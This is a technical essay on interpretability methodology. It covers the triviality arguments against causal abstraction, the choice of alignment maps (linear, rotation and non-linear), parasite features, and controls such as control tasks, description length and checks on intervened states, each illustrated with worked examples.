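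Curtis-Trudel lists seven types of constraint that philosophers have proposed, including causal, representational and naturalness constraints, and finds none clearly better than the rest. He instead compares computation to counting. The same pile of cards is 52 if we count cards and 1 if we count packs, but counting is not trivial, because the context determines what to count. Similarly, he argues, a claim about computation has real content once the context determines a particular way of labelling the system's states.

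The XOR example supports him. The map built for "V XOR *b*" gets all sixteen interventions right for that model, but only twelve for the rival model, which outputs 1 whenever V and the base's *a* disagree and otherwise gives the base's usual answer. The twelve are all eight interventions in which the source and the base have the same *a*, and four of the other eight. The claim becomes trivial when we choose a new map for each model. This is a problem for interpretability because a hidden layer, unlike a card game, has no agreed way of labelling its states, and distributed alignment search chooses the labels to suit the model under test.

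### Is it the stronger argument?

Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as "an even stronger triviality argument" than Putnam's and Searle's. They are right in the sense that it defeats a more demanding definition. Putnam's basic construction defeats an account that requires only matching sequences of states. The theorem applies even when the variables must be separately adjustable and the results must be correct under interventions, requirements that many people expected to prevent triviality.

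The theorem also goes beyond what philosophers had established about the stricter accounts. Shagrir (2012) argued in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that even under these accounts, the laws of nature permit systems that implement several different complex automata at once, which is a weaker result than Putnam's. With unrestricted maps, the theorem guarantees that every network meeting its conditions implements all the algorithms that fit the network and give the right outputs.

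But the theorem applies to fewer systems than Putnam's argument. It does not cover rocks, walls or buckets of water, or networks that get the task wrong or lose information about their inputs. It also assumes that the whole layer can be recoded without restriction, which at least one earlier causal account, the 1996 account with separate regions, does not allow. Geiger and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the result plausibly extends to all the causal accounts philosophers had proposed earlier. They still accept the permissive definition of implementation, and look for the missing constraints in what makes a good explanation.

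## Choosing which maps to allow

An analyst has to rule out some alignment maps for a high score to count as evidence. A good restriction excludes false accounts of the network without excluding true ones. The analyst also needs a reason for the restriction that does not depend on the hypothesis under test. If someone allows a kind of map only because it gave their preferred algorithm a high score, the score is no longer evidence for that algorithm.

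### From single neurons to non-linear maps

The options differ in what an interchange intervention can do to a layer. If the map is linear and the variable has a single coordinate, the formula for the intervention reduces to

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

We measure the difference between source and base along the read direction *r*, then move the base along the write direction *w*. Stricter maps allow fewer choices of *r* and *w*.

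| Maps allowed | Read and write directions | Assumption about encoding | Choices for one coordinate in a layer of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as they are | The same, along one neuron | Each variable has its own neurons | 16 options |
| Rotations | The same, at any angle | Variables lie in perpendicular subspaces | 15 adjustable numbers |
| All invertible linear maps | Can differ | Variables lie in linear subspaces at any angle | 30 adjustable numbers |
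| Limited non-linear maps | Can change with the base and source | Depends on the form of the map | As many as the analyst allows |

A network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat neurons as special. This reason comes from the architecture, not from any test result. But the restriction also excludes true claims, as the small "and" network showed.

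Rotations deal with that case, but they cannot isolate variables encoded along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer encodes *x* along (1, 0) and *z* along (0.6, 0.8). A rotation that reads along (1, 0) picks up *x* + 0.6*z*, so a swap also transfers part of *z*. A rotation that reads along (0.8, −0.6) picks up only *x*, but it must also write along that direction, which lowers *z* by 0.6 for every unit by which *x* rises. A general linear map can read along (1, −0.75) and write along (1, 0), which changes *x* by the right amount and leaves *z* alone. Ordinary training does not force a network to keep its variables perpendicular. Rotations assume it does partly for convenience, because they are easy to invert and cannot amplify a difference between source and base.

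### The case for linear maps

Each neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can extract any linear coordinate in one step, whereas a non-linear code takes extra computation to decode. Neuroscientists who relate brain recordings to computational models by linear regression use a similar rule of thumb, that some later system can probably use information if it is linearly decodable.

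Linear maps also have a good record. Geiger and colleagues list work that used them to find causal variables for arithmetic, entity binding (keeping track of which property belongs to which object), factual recall, sentiment, truthfulness and syntax. This record is weaker evidence for linear maps than it seems, because all of this work assumed that the relevant structure would be linear, and a search restricted to linear codes cannot find any other kind. It is still some evidence, since the searches could have found nothing.

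The main strength of the argument from later layers is that it does not depend on the algorithm under test. But it describes only a tendency, because a deep network has many layers in which to decode something complicated. Sutter and colleagues also see no reason in principle why a network that computes non-linear functions should encode everything linearly.

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode some concepts linearly, and the strong version is that they encode all of them linearly. The evidence supports the weak version. But an analyst who rejects an algorithm because no linear map fits it must assume something closer to the strong version, at least for that algorithm's variables.

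Research on the board game Othello shows how hard it can be to tell which case applies. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a small GPT model trained on Othello games represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by describing each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. A linear map can therefore fail because the analyst chose the wrong high-level variable.

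### Circles and helices

Some codes that researchers cite as evidence against linearity can be captured by a linear map to more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and use these circles to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday.

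We can place day *k* of the week at (cos 2π*k*/7, sin 2π*k*/7). The cosine alone does not identify the day, because it takes only four different values for the seven days. But the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. If the analyst gives the variable two coordinates, a rotation can find the plane, and replacing both coordinates with those from another day changes the day. The same reasoning applies to the helix that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found in language models' representations of numbers. A simple helix combines a circle with a straight line, so it fits in three dimensions. Sutter and colleagues count both among the evidence for non-linear encoding, whereas Geiger and colleagues describe the circles as multi-dimensional but linear. The second description is more useful for choosing a map, because an analyst can allow for these codes by adding coordinates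 while keeping the map linear.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) raises doubts about what such a circle represents. It fits a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moves activations along the curve in equal steps. In layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The paper also tests whether the spaces between days encode anything. Moving halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.

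Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They are cautious about the sensitivity measurements, because nobody yet knows what causes the flat regions, and they have not tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and co-authors, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute the answer.

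Interchange interventions between days of the week cannot show whether a model represents the day as a continuous position on a ring or as one of seven separate states, because every value they copy belongs to one of the seven days. The same plane passes the test under either interpretation, so the score does not support the claim that the variable is continuous.

Another of their results suggests where a linear map might really fail. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activation usually stayed near one day's direction but was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than for an unambiguous prompt. If later layers used that distance as a measure of confidence, the angle would encode the day and the radius would encode the confidence. Changing the day without changing the confidence would then require a map to polar coordinates, which is not linear. The experiment measured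 only where the activations lie, so we don't know from it whether the model uses the radius this way.

### A code that no linear map can separate

The clearest counterexample to the strong version comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. These gated recurrent networks process one symbol at a time and keep a running state. The smallest ones used size instead of direction to distinguish symbols at different positions, which Csordás and colleagues call an "onion" representation.

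A toy version stores the sequence in a single number. The first position has a scale of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, so the digits 3, 1, 2 become 3.12. Changing the second digit from 1 to 4 means adding 0.3. But reading the second digit requires first identifying the 3 and subtracting it, which no linear function can do. Copying the number from another sequence replaces all three digits. The real networks have many more dimensions, but a symbol points in the same direction whatever its position, so every direction mixes information from all positions.

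The researchers first used a version of distributed alignment search to look for a linear subspace for each position, then one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tested an onion intervention, which adds the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by a factor that depends on position. The table gives the share of interventions that produced exactly the right sequence.

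| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

All the networks repeated at least 95 per cent of new sequences correctly, but an analyst who allowed only linear maps would have found no trace of how the smallest ones did it. The linear search succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, which suggests that a weak search was not the only reason it failed here.

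A high score for the onion intervention does not by itself show that a network uses an onion code. In the last row, the intervention scores even higher on the largest networks than on the smallest, although the largest have a separate linear subspace for each position. The stronger evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that linear maps fail on them and that their gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state, close gradually and all together. In the largest network, groups of gates close sharply at different positions.

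Non-linear maps need not be especially flexible. For a network of 64 units with 30 possible symbols, the onion intervention has 2,176 adjustable numbers and a rotation has 2,016. At 1,024 units, the onion intervention has about 35,000 and a rotation has about 524,000. The form of the onion intervention also did not come from the score, since Csordás and colleagues proposed it after looking at the gates. Fixing the form in this way is a better limit on a non-linear map than capping the size of a general-purpose one, because it amounts to a specific claim about the encoding that could be wrong. It would miss any non-linear code with a different form.

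It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. An onion code suits a network that retrieves items in a fixed order, and nobody has shown that transformers use such a code. Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. But few studies have looked for examples with non-linear maps, so the lack of them is only weak evidence against non-linear encoding.

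### Parasite features

Linear maps can also give a wrong account of a network. The earlier neuron that records a subject's gender but has no outgoing connections is an example of what Sutter and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, call a parasite feature. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it links two causally unrelated directions, a discriminative direction and a steering direction. The discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. Moving the activations along the steering direction changes the output.

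General linear maps are more prone to this than rotations because they can read along one direction and write along another. Suppose the layer holds two numbers. The first encodes gender, and the verb is plural when the second is above 0. "Man" gives (−1, −2) and "woman" gives (1, −2), so both take a singular verb. If we rotate the axes and copy one coordinate from "woman" into "man", the second number rises by at most 1, so the verb stays singular. A linear map that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 2) moves "man" to (1, 2), and the verb becomes plural. The same freedom allowed a linear map to handle *x* and *z* correctly, but in that case *x* did vary along the write direction. Here, whether the verb is singular or plural does not vary with the subject's gender.

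Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist under fairly mild conditions. Take the case where the two directions are perpendicular, and let the map write λ units along the steering direction for each unit it reads along the discriminative one. A swap between inputs from different classes has to push any activation past the steering threshold, while a swap within a class must not push any activation across it. Both requirements hold if

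$$\frac{S + T}{2D} < \lambda < \frac{G}{W}$$

where *D* is the least distance of any input from the midpoint between the classes along the discriminative direction, and *W* is the greatest spread within a class. Along the steering direction, *S* is the largest value that any input produces, *T* is the threshold, and *G* is the smallest gap between an input's value and the threshold. A suitable λ exists whenever the classes are tight and far apart. Rotations cannot amplify, so their version of the theorem requires *D* to be greater than *S* + *T*, along with a limit on the spread within each class.

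An exact match also requires that the network's ordinary answers already agree with the algorithm, because copying a value from an input into itself changes nothing. The theorem doesn't list this condition. The network's ordinary answers don't follow the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", so the experiment on that rule shows only that a map can produce the predicted changes when the source and base differ in gender.

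That experiment used Pythia-1B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-2 Medium. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the new coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best such map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best map of each kind multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the search to rotations would have offered little protection there.

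The second experiment tests an algorithm that people have seriously proposed, unlike the gender rule. To add two-digit numbers, a model might compute a variable that records whether to carry a one. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 per cent of these sums correctly. Take 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, as the source. Copying the carry variable from the source into the base should change the base's answer to 81. The experiment found no such variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps achieved high accuracy in layer 20.

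Sutter and colleagues then checked what the map had found:

- Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the two-coordinate space, while the answer changed along the other. When they fitted the same kind of map to real agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B, inputs lay in the regions that produced their own answers.
- Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1.
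- They fitted new maps in which the carry was supposed to change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 instead of by 10. Every one of these maps worked on at least 96.6 per cent of test cases.

The last check is the most persuasive. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, yet the search succeeded with 7, so its success with 10 is little evidence of a carry variable. The removal test is weaker, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. These checks don't prove that Llama has no carry variable. If the model encodes one non-linearly, or along directions that are not perpendicular to its other variables, restricting the maps to rotations excludes a true claim.

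The definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues admit is hard to define inside a network. They offer two conditions, either of which is sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along one does not affect the decision boundary of the other. We can say that gender and verb number are unrelated because we understand English grammar. If a network does something people do not understand, we may not be able to judge whether two properties are unrelated until we know the algorithm.

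### The earlier dispute over subspace interventions

Researchers argued about a narrower version of this problem in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space, so it does not affect later layers. The other is dormant, which means that its value is the same for every input, but changing that value would change the output. Intervening along the direction halfway between them appears to control the output. Makelov and co-authors considered such results unfaithful because they exploit the null space.

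Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied that a genuine variable can also have a component in the null space. Suppose a layer stores *x* twice, as (*x*, *x*), and the next layer uses only the first copy. The natural direction for *x* is then the diagonal, half of which the next layer ignores. Swapping along the diagonal still produces exactly the state that the source would have produced, so there is nothing wrong with it. (Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop distributed alignment search, is a co-author of both papers.)

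The reply seems right, because a ban on using the null space would exclude true claims like this one, but it does not defend every such intervention. The parasite definition avoids the objection by not mentioning the null space. The discriminative direction may encode something the model uses for another task, and the steering direction may vary in ordinary runs. On this view, the illusions Makelov and co-authors described are a special case of parasite features, and the fault is in linking two things that are separate in the network.

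### Several algorithms can fit one network

An analyst who avoids parasites may still find more than one algorithm that fits a network. Sutter and colleagues credit Maxime Méloux and co-authors (2025) with showing that causal abstraction does not in general identify a unique algorithm.

In the small "and" network, for example, one rotation matches the hidden layer to an algorithm with two variables that hold the two inputs. Another rotation, which uses the sum h₁ + h₂ as a coordinate, matches the same layer to an algorithm in which a single variable already holds the answer and the output copies it. Copying the sum from a source always gives the source's answer, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms correctly predict the result of every swap, but only the second implies that the network has combined the inputs by this layer. The first describes the layer better because the layer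 is only a rotated copy of the inputs.

Restricting the maps further does not help here. If we allow only the strictest maps, which use the neurons without transforming them, the two-variable algorithm fails even though it is the more accurate one. The other algorithm still passes when we assign both hidden units to its variable, because a swap then replaces the whole layer.

It isn't always a problem when a network fits more than one algorithm. The hand-designed equality network fits both the three-comparison algorithm and the one that stores only whether the first pair matches, but the second algorithm just leaves out a variable of the first. Sutter and colleagues also point out that a unique match between a network and an algorithm could still be parasitic.

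### Blocks that keep their causal meaning

Another approach is to ask which changes of coordinates are harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a correct constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block of low-level coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it consists of an invertible function within each block, possibly non-linear, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, with the assignment of blocks to variables updated to match.

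Their counterexample has two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each its own block. It replaces x₁ with "x₁ XOR x₂" and keeps x₂ unchanged. Setting the old x₁ to 0 now means copying the second new coordinate into the first. This is not an ordinary intervention, because the value it sets depends on the state of the system. The recoding of the circuit M\*, which replaced D2 with eq(D1, D2), mixes two variables in nearly the same way. The theorem therefore gives a principled reason to be suspicious of that recoding if we have grounds for treating D1 and D2 as the system's real parts.

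The guarantee covers all abstractions on the given blocks, so a map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose a high-level variable is x₁ XOR x₂ and both coordinates are in its block. XORing each coordinate with the same bit from another block leaves the variable unchanged, because the two changes cancel. A ban on all mixing would exclude this harmless case too.

As a restriction on alignment maps, the rule is stricter than it may appear. If a map acts only within blocks and the analyst swaps whole blocks, the map cancels out:

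$$\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_1(\text{source block 1}),\ \phi_2(\text{base block 2})\big) = (\text{source block 1},\ \text{base block 2})$$

The intervention is the same as it would be with no map. Non-linear functions within a block are safe because they add nothing to the test, and the result depends entirely on how the analyst chose the blocks.

Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given and do not say how to find them. Other theorems show that blocks can be identified from data under assumptions about how the data arose, which would justify the choice of blocks independently of any interchange score. The paper's experiment used artificial data that met such assumptions. Four of ten additional networks reconstructed the data well enough to keep, and interventions designed for a reference network worked on those four with small errors. Extending this to real networks is still an open problem.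 In a language model's layer, an analyst would usually have to find the blocks with something like distributed alignment search, which again raises the question of which maps to allow.

### Constraints from linguistic theory

Restrictions can also come from knowledge of the task. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call alignment maps "almost unconstrained" and propose restricting them to subspaces consistent with the rules linguists have described. They also recommend testing whether each supposed variable is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and measuring how localized it is.

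One of their examples is nasal assimilation in Turkish, in which "n" becomes the "ng" sound (written ŋ) before "g". The form *sen+ge* becomes *seŋge*, while *sen+de* stays *sende*. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should give *senge*, and switching it on where it does not belong should give *seŋde*. The model would not normally produce either form, so the rule makes specific predictions about interventions before anyone fits a map. The poster proposes these tests but does not report results for them.

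The linguistic rules have an unusually independent justification, because linguists worked them out from human languages without looking at any network. They would rule out the claim that a subject's gender controls the number of its verb. But a linguistic rule mainly restricts the high-level model, and a flexible enough map can fit a silly rule as easily as a well-motivated one. Salhan and Voudouris do not give a precise test of whether a subspace is "consistent with" a rule, so their proposal needs a separate limit on the maps. The proposal could also exclude true claims, since a network that learned from text may produce the right forms by a method that no linguist has described.

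## Using control cases and complexity limits

Even with a well-chosen restriction, it is still unclear whether a particular map found a variable in the network or computed the variable itself. An analyst can check by fitting the same kind of map in a case where there is nothing to find. If the map scores as well there, the original score is weak evidence about the network. Researchers developed this approach for probes several years before they needed it for alignment maps.

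### Control tasks for probes

A probe that identifies each word's part of speech from a language model's activations may be reading grammatical information that the model encoded. Or it may have learned for itself which words are usually nouns. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. The model has no reason to encode random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

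$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had a selectivity of only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. The two are almost equally accurate, but the larger probe could have got much further than the linear one by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

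The subtraction is not exact. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Control tasks are still standard despite these problems, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes.

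### Accuracy-complexity curves

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as a goal by itself. A flexible enough probe can recover anything in the original sentence. But if only the simplest probes are allowed, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is often a code that merely identifies the word.

They therefore trained many probes and kept those that no other probe beat on both accuracy and complexity. These form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarizes the result. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75. The third is not on the frontier because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The area is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.58.

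One way Pimentel and colleagues measured a probe's complexity was by how well it could memorize shuffled labels. By this measure, the area under the curve for English dependency parsing (working out which words depend on which) was 0.57 for the language model BERT, 0.40 for fixed word vectors and 0.39 for random ones. They advise publishing the curve along with the area.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any model. After each block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With *K* kinds of label and blocks that end after *t*₁,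 *t*₂, …, *t*_S labels, the total number of bits is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels.

For example, eight yes-or-no labels can be split into blocks that end after the second, fourth and eighth labels. The first two labels take 2 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, and each of the last four 0.95, the total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.94 bits. If the labels are random, every probability stays at about 0.5 and the total is about 8 bits, even if a probe trained on all eight labels could reproduce them perfectly.

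This measure correctly showed that real tags were easier to extract than random ones in a case where accuracy indicated the opposite. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, a large probe scored 96.3 per cent on random tags and 93.7 on real ones. But the random tags took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000. A second version, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave 267,000 for the random tags and 163,000 for the real ones.

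### Three controls for an alignment map

The same checks apply to alignment maps. For the control, the analyst fits the same class of map with the same amount of training but changes one thing, then reports the difference between the real IIA and the control IIA.

| Control | What changes | What a high control score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | The map can supply what the network never learned |
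| False algorithm | The high-level model predicts other results | The map can produce effects that do not reflect the network's own method |
| Shuffled variable | Inputs get random values of the variable | The map can memorize which input has which value |

For the network trained to run And-Or-And, a rotation gives 1.00 for the true algorithm and 0.75 for And-Or, a difference of 0.25. With the reversible map, the difference is almost zero. The eight-layer map on the name task also gives a difference of almost zero when the control is an untrained network.

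An untrained network can be a misleading control because training changes how easily a map can tell inputs apart. The untrained versions of the two smallest Pythia models scored higher than the trained ones. A false algorithm may score badly only because it is harder to fit, as the first-argument algorithm was in the equality task. The false algorithm should therefore have as many variables as the real one and change the output about as often. Trying several false algorithms also helps. In the addition experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the real carry rule could score at most 3.4 points higher than the false ones.

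Shuffling needs the most care. In the name task, we could label prompts "ABAB" or "ABBA" at random and keep the rule that copying a different label changes the answer. But if each prompt has its own random label, no map can predict the label of a new prompt, so the control score will be poor even for a map that could memorize thousands of labels. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by attaching random tags to words, which recur across sentences. For the name task, we could attach the random label to whichever name appears first in the prompt and test on new prompts that use names seen in training.

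Two recent probe studies show that the choice of what to shuffle matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a parity task, the control probes stayed at 50 per cent while the real ones reached almost 100. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in the text, because a probe might predict success from position alone. All 50 of its main probes still beat their controls.

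Random-label controls mainly detect memorization. An alignment map can also compute a variable from other information in the layer, using a rule that works on new inputs, and random-label controls would not detect this. A false but systematic algorithm is the better control for that problem.

### How CausalGym used a control

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several ways of finding a single direction that controls a grammatical choice, such as "he" or "she", in the Pythia models. It measured the effect of a swap as the shift in log odds towards the source's word. If the odds are 4 to 1 for "he" before the swap and 4 to 1 for "she" after it, the effect is ln(4 × 4) = 2.77.

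The control task replaces the two answers with "dog" and "give", and DAS is trained to produce those instead. If the swap moved the odds of "give" over "dog" from even to 3 to 1, the control effect would be ln 3 = 1.10 and the selectivity would be 1.67. The table gives averages over 29 tasks and includes a linear probe's direction for comparison.

| Model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
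|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

(Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap that moves the control words the wrong way counts as negative.)

DAS had by far the largest effects, but in the larger models it was less selective than the probe. Arora and colleagues suggest that much of its advantage comes from using the model's outputs during training.

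Their control changes the answers but keeps the inputs in the same groups. The model may well encode the subject's gender, but it has no rule that connects gender to "dog". A high control score therefore shows that the search can attach a real distinction to an unrelated output, which is how parasite features arise. We would have to shuffle the groups to test whether the search can also produce a distinction that the model doesn't encode.

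### Comparing a part with the whole state

Control tasks and untrained networks test a whole task or a whole network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that neither checks the particular place where the analyst intervened. They propose copying the entire state at that place from the source as a reference, which requires no training. In CausalGym's published results, DAS had a larger effect than this full copy in 251 of 261 cases, often two or three times as large.

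Swapping part of a state can change the output more than swapping the whole state. Suppose the whole swap raises two coordinates by 1 each, and the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The whole swap adds 2 to the output, but swapping only the first coordinate adds 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can exceed the whole only when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the variable more cleanly. The usual DAS loss rewards larger effects and so favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the loss to target the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

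They recommend dividing the learned direction's effect by the effect of the whole-state swap in its most favourable context, and reporting the result. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie review, this ratio was 0.97 at the word "sweet" in layer 8 and 8.5 at "cherished" in layer 10. If the learned direction has a detectable effect at a location but the whole-state swap does not, they advise against concluding that the network uses that location.

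This check would expose the parasite that linked gender to verb number, because copying the whole state from "woman" into "man" leaves the verb singular. It helps less with algorithms that have several variables. In the addition example, copying the whole state gives the source's answer, 29, while the high-level model predicts 81, so the whole-state swap doesn't show how large the predicted change should be.

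### Why there is no exchange rate

Suppose a rotation scores 0.85 and a reversible map scores 0.95. To choose between them, we could subtract a penalty for complexity:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{IIA} - \lambda C$$

If the rotation has a complexity of 1 and the reversible map has a complexity of 4, the reversible map scores better than the rotation when λ is below about 0.033. But the definition of causal abstraction does not determine λ or the reversible map's complexity.

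Pimentel and colleagues call measuring a probe's complexity "a very open problem". One can count its parameters, test how well it memorizes random labels, or consider the hardest labelling it could fit, and these measures may disagree. Even when complexity is measured only by parameter count, which of two kinds of map is more complex can depend on the size of the network, as it does for rotations and the onion intervention.

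Description length seems to solve this, since it measures both fit and complexity in bits. We would fit the alignment map on one block of interventions, then encode the predicted outputs of the next block using the network's probabilities after each new intervention. A map that needs many examples would have a long code. This is probably true of the map for the untrained 31M model, whose loss fell late.

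But the description length also depends on what sender and receiver agree in advance. Pimentel and colleagues note that when the code includes the weights, one can always choose the prior (the assumption about which weights are likely) to favour some probes over others. In the block-by-block version, the choice of map and training method has a similar effect. Even with an agreed code, we learn only which map describes the interventions most concisely. A parasitic linear map may have a shorter description than the network's true non-linear encoding. To favour the true map reliably, the rate would have to reflect how often networks encode variables in each way, which researchers do not yet know.

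Measures of causal abstraction in other fields face the same problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that people can still contrive a map that passes its metric. It lists three partial safeguards: using separate groups of variables, penalizing maps that assume away causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

We can plot IIA against complexity for the real case and for each control without first choosing how to weigh IIA against complexity (λ). Where the real curve lies clearly above the others, the comparison at that complexity doesn't depend on λ. The theorem implies that for many false algorithms the curves must eventually meet, so the useful information is how far apart they are before that and at what complexity they meet. For the And-Or-And network, reporting only the reversible map's score would have hidden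 the evidence for the right algorithm.

### Where the intervened states end up

Another check is to compare the activations that an intervention creates with those that ordinary inputs produce. In the XOR example, the map sent one recombination to *t* = 14, although no input produced a *t* above 0.4. If a network reaches the predicted answer only from states it never normally enters, its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

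Simple maps cause such departures too. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes natural states that fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc. Every swap produces a natural state only if every combination of coordinate values occurs naturally. This holds in the first hidden layer of the hand-designed equality network, because the two pairs of inputs vary independently.

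Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the points in another. If the natural states are 0 and 1 and the intervened ones are 1.1 and 0, the best matching moves one point by 0.1 and leaves the other in place, so the average is 0.05. As a baseline, they compare natural states with other natural states. The distance was above the baseline for all three methods they tested in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to describe them with a few features), and a version of DAS.

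Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to many claims if adding it to natural states never changes the later computation. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network answers A when the sum of three ReLU units is above zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

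The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). At this state, the first two units output 0 and the third outputs 0.5. The answer changes to A as intended, but the change comes from the third unit, which outputs 0 for all four natural states.

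Such a change can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives A in some contexts and the unrelated answer C in others. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. A departure that doesn't change the final output can still invalidate a claim about the intermediate layers.

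To classify a departure, Grant and colleagues fit a flat surface to the nearest natural states and measure the intervened state's offset from it. They then add that offset to other natural states and check whether the output changes. They warn that this method is only approximate and can miss effects that occur only in contexts they didn't test.

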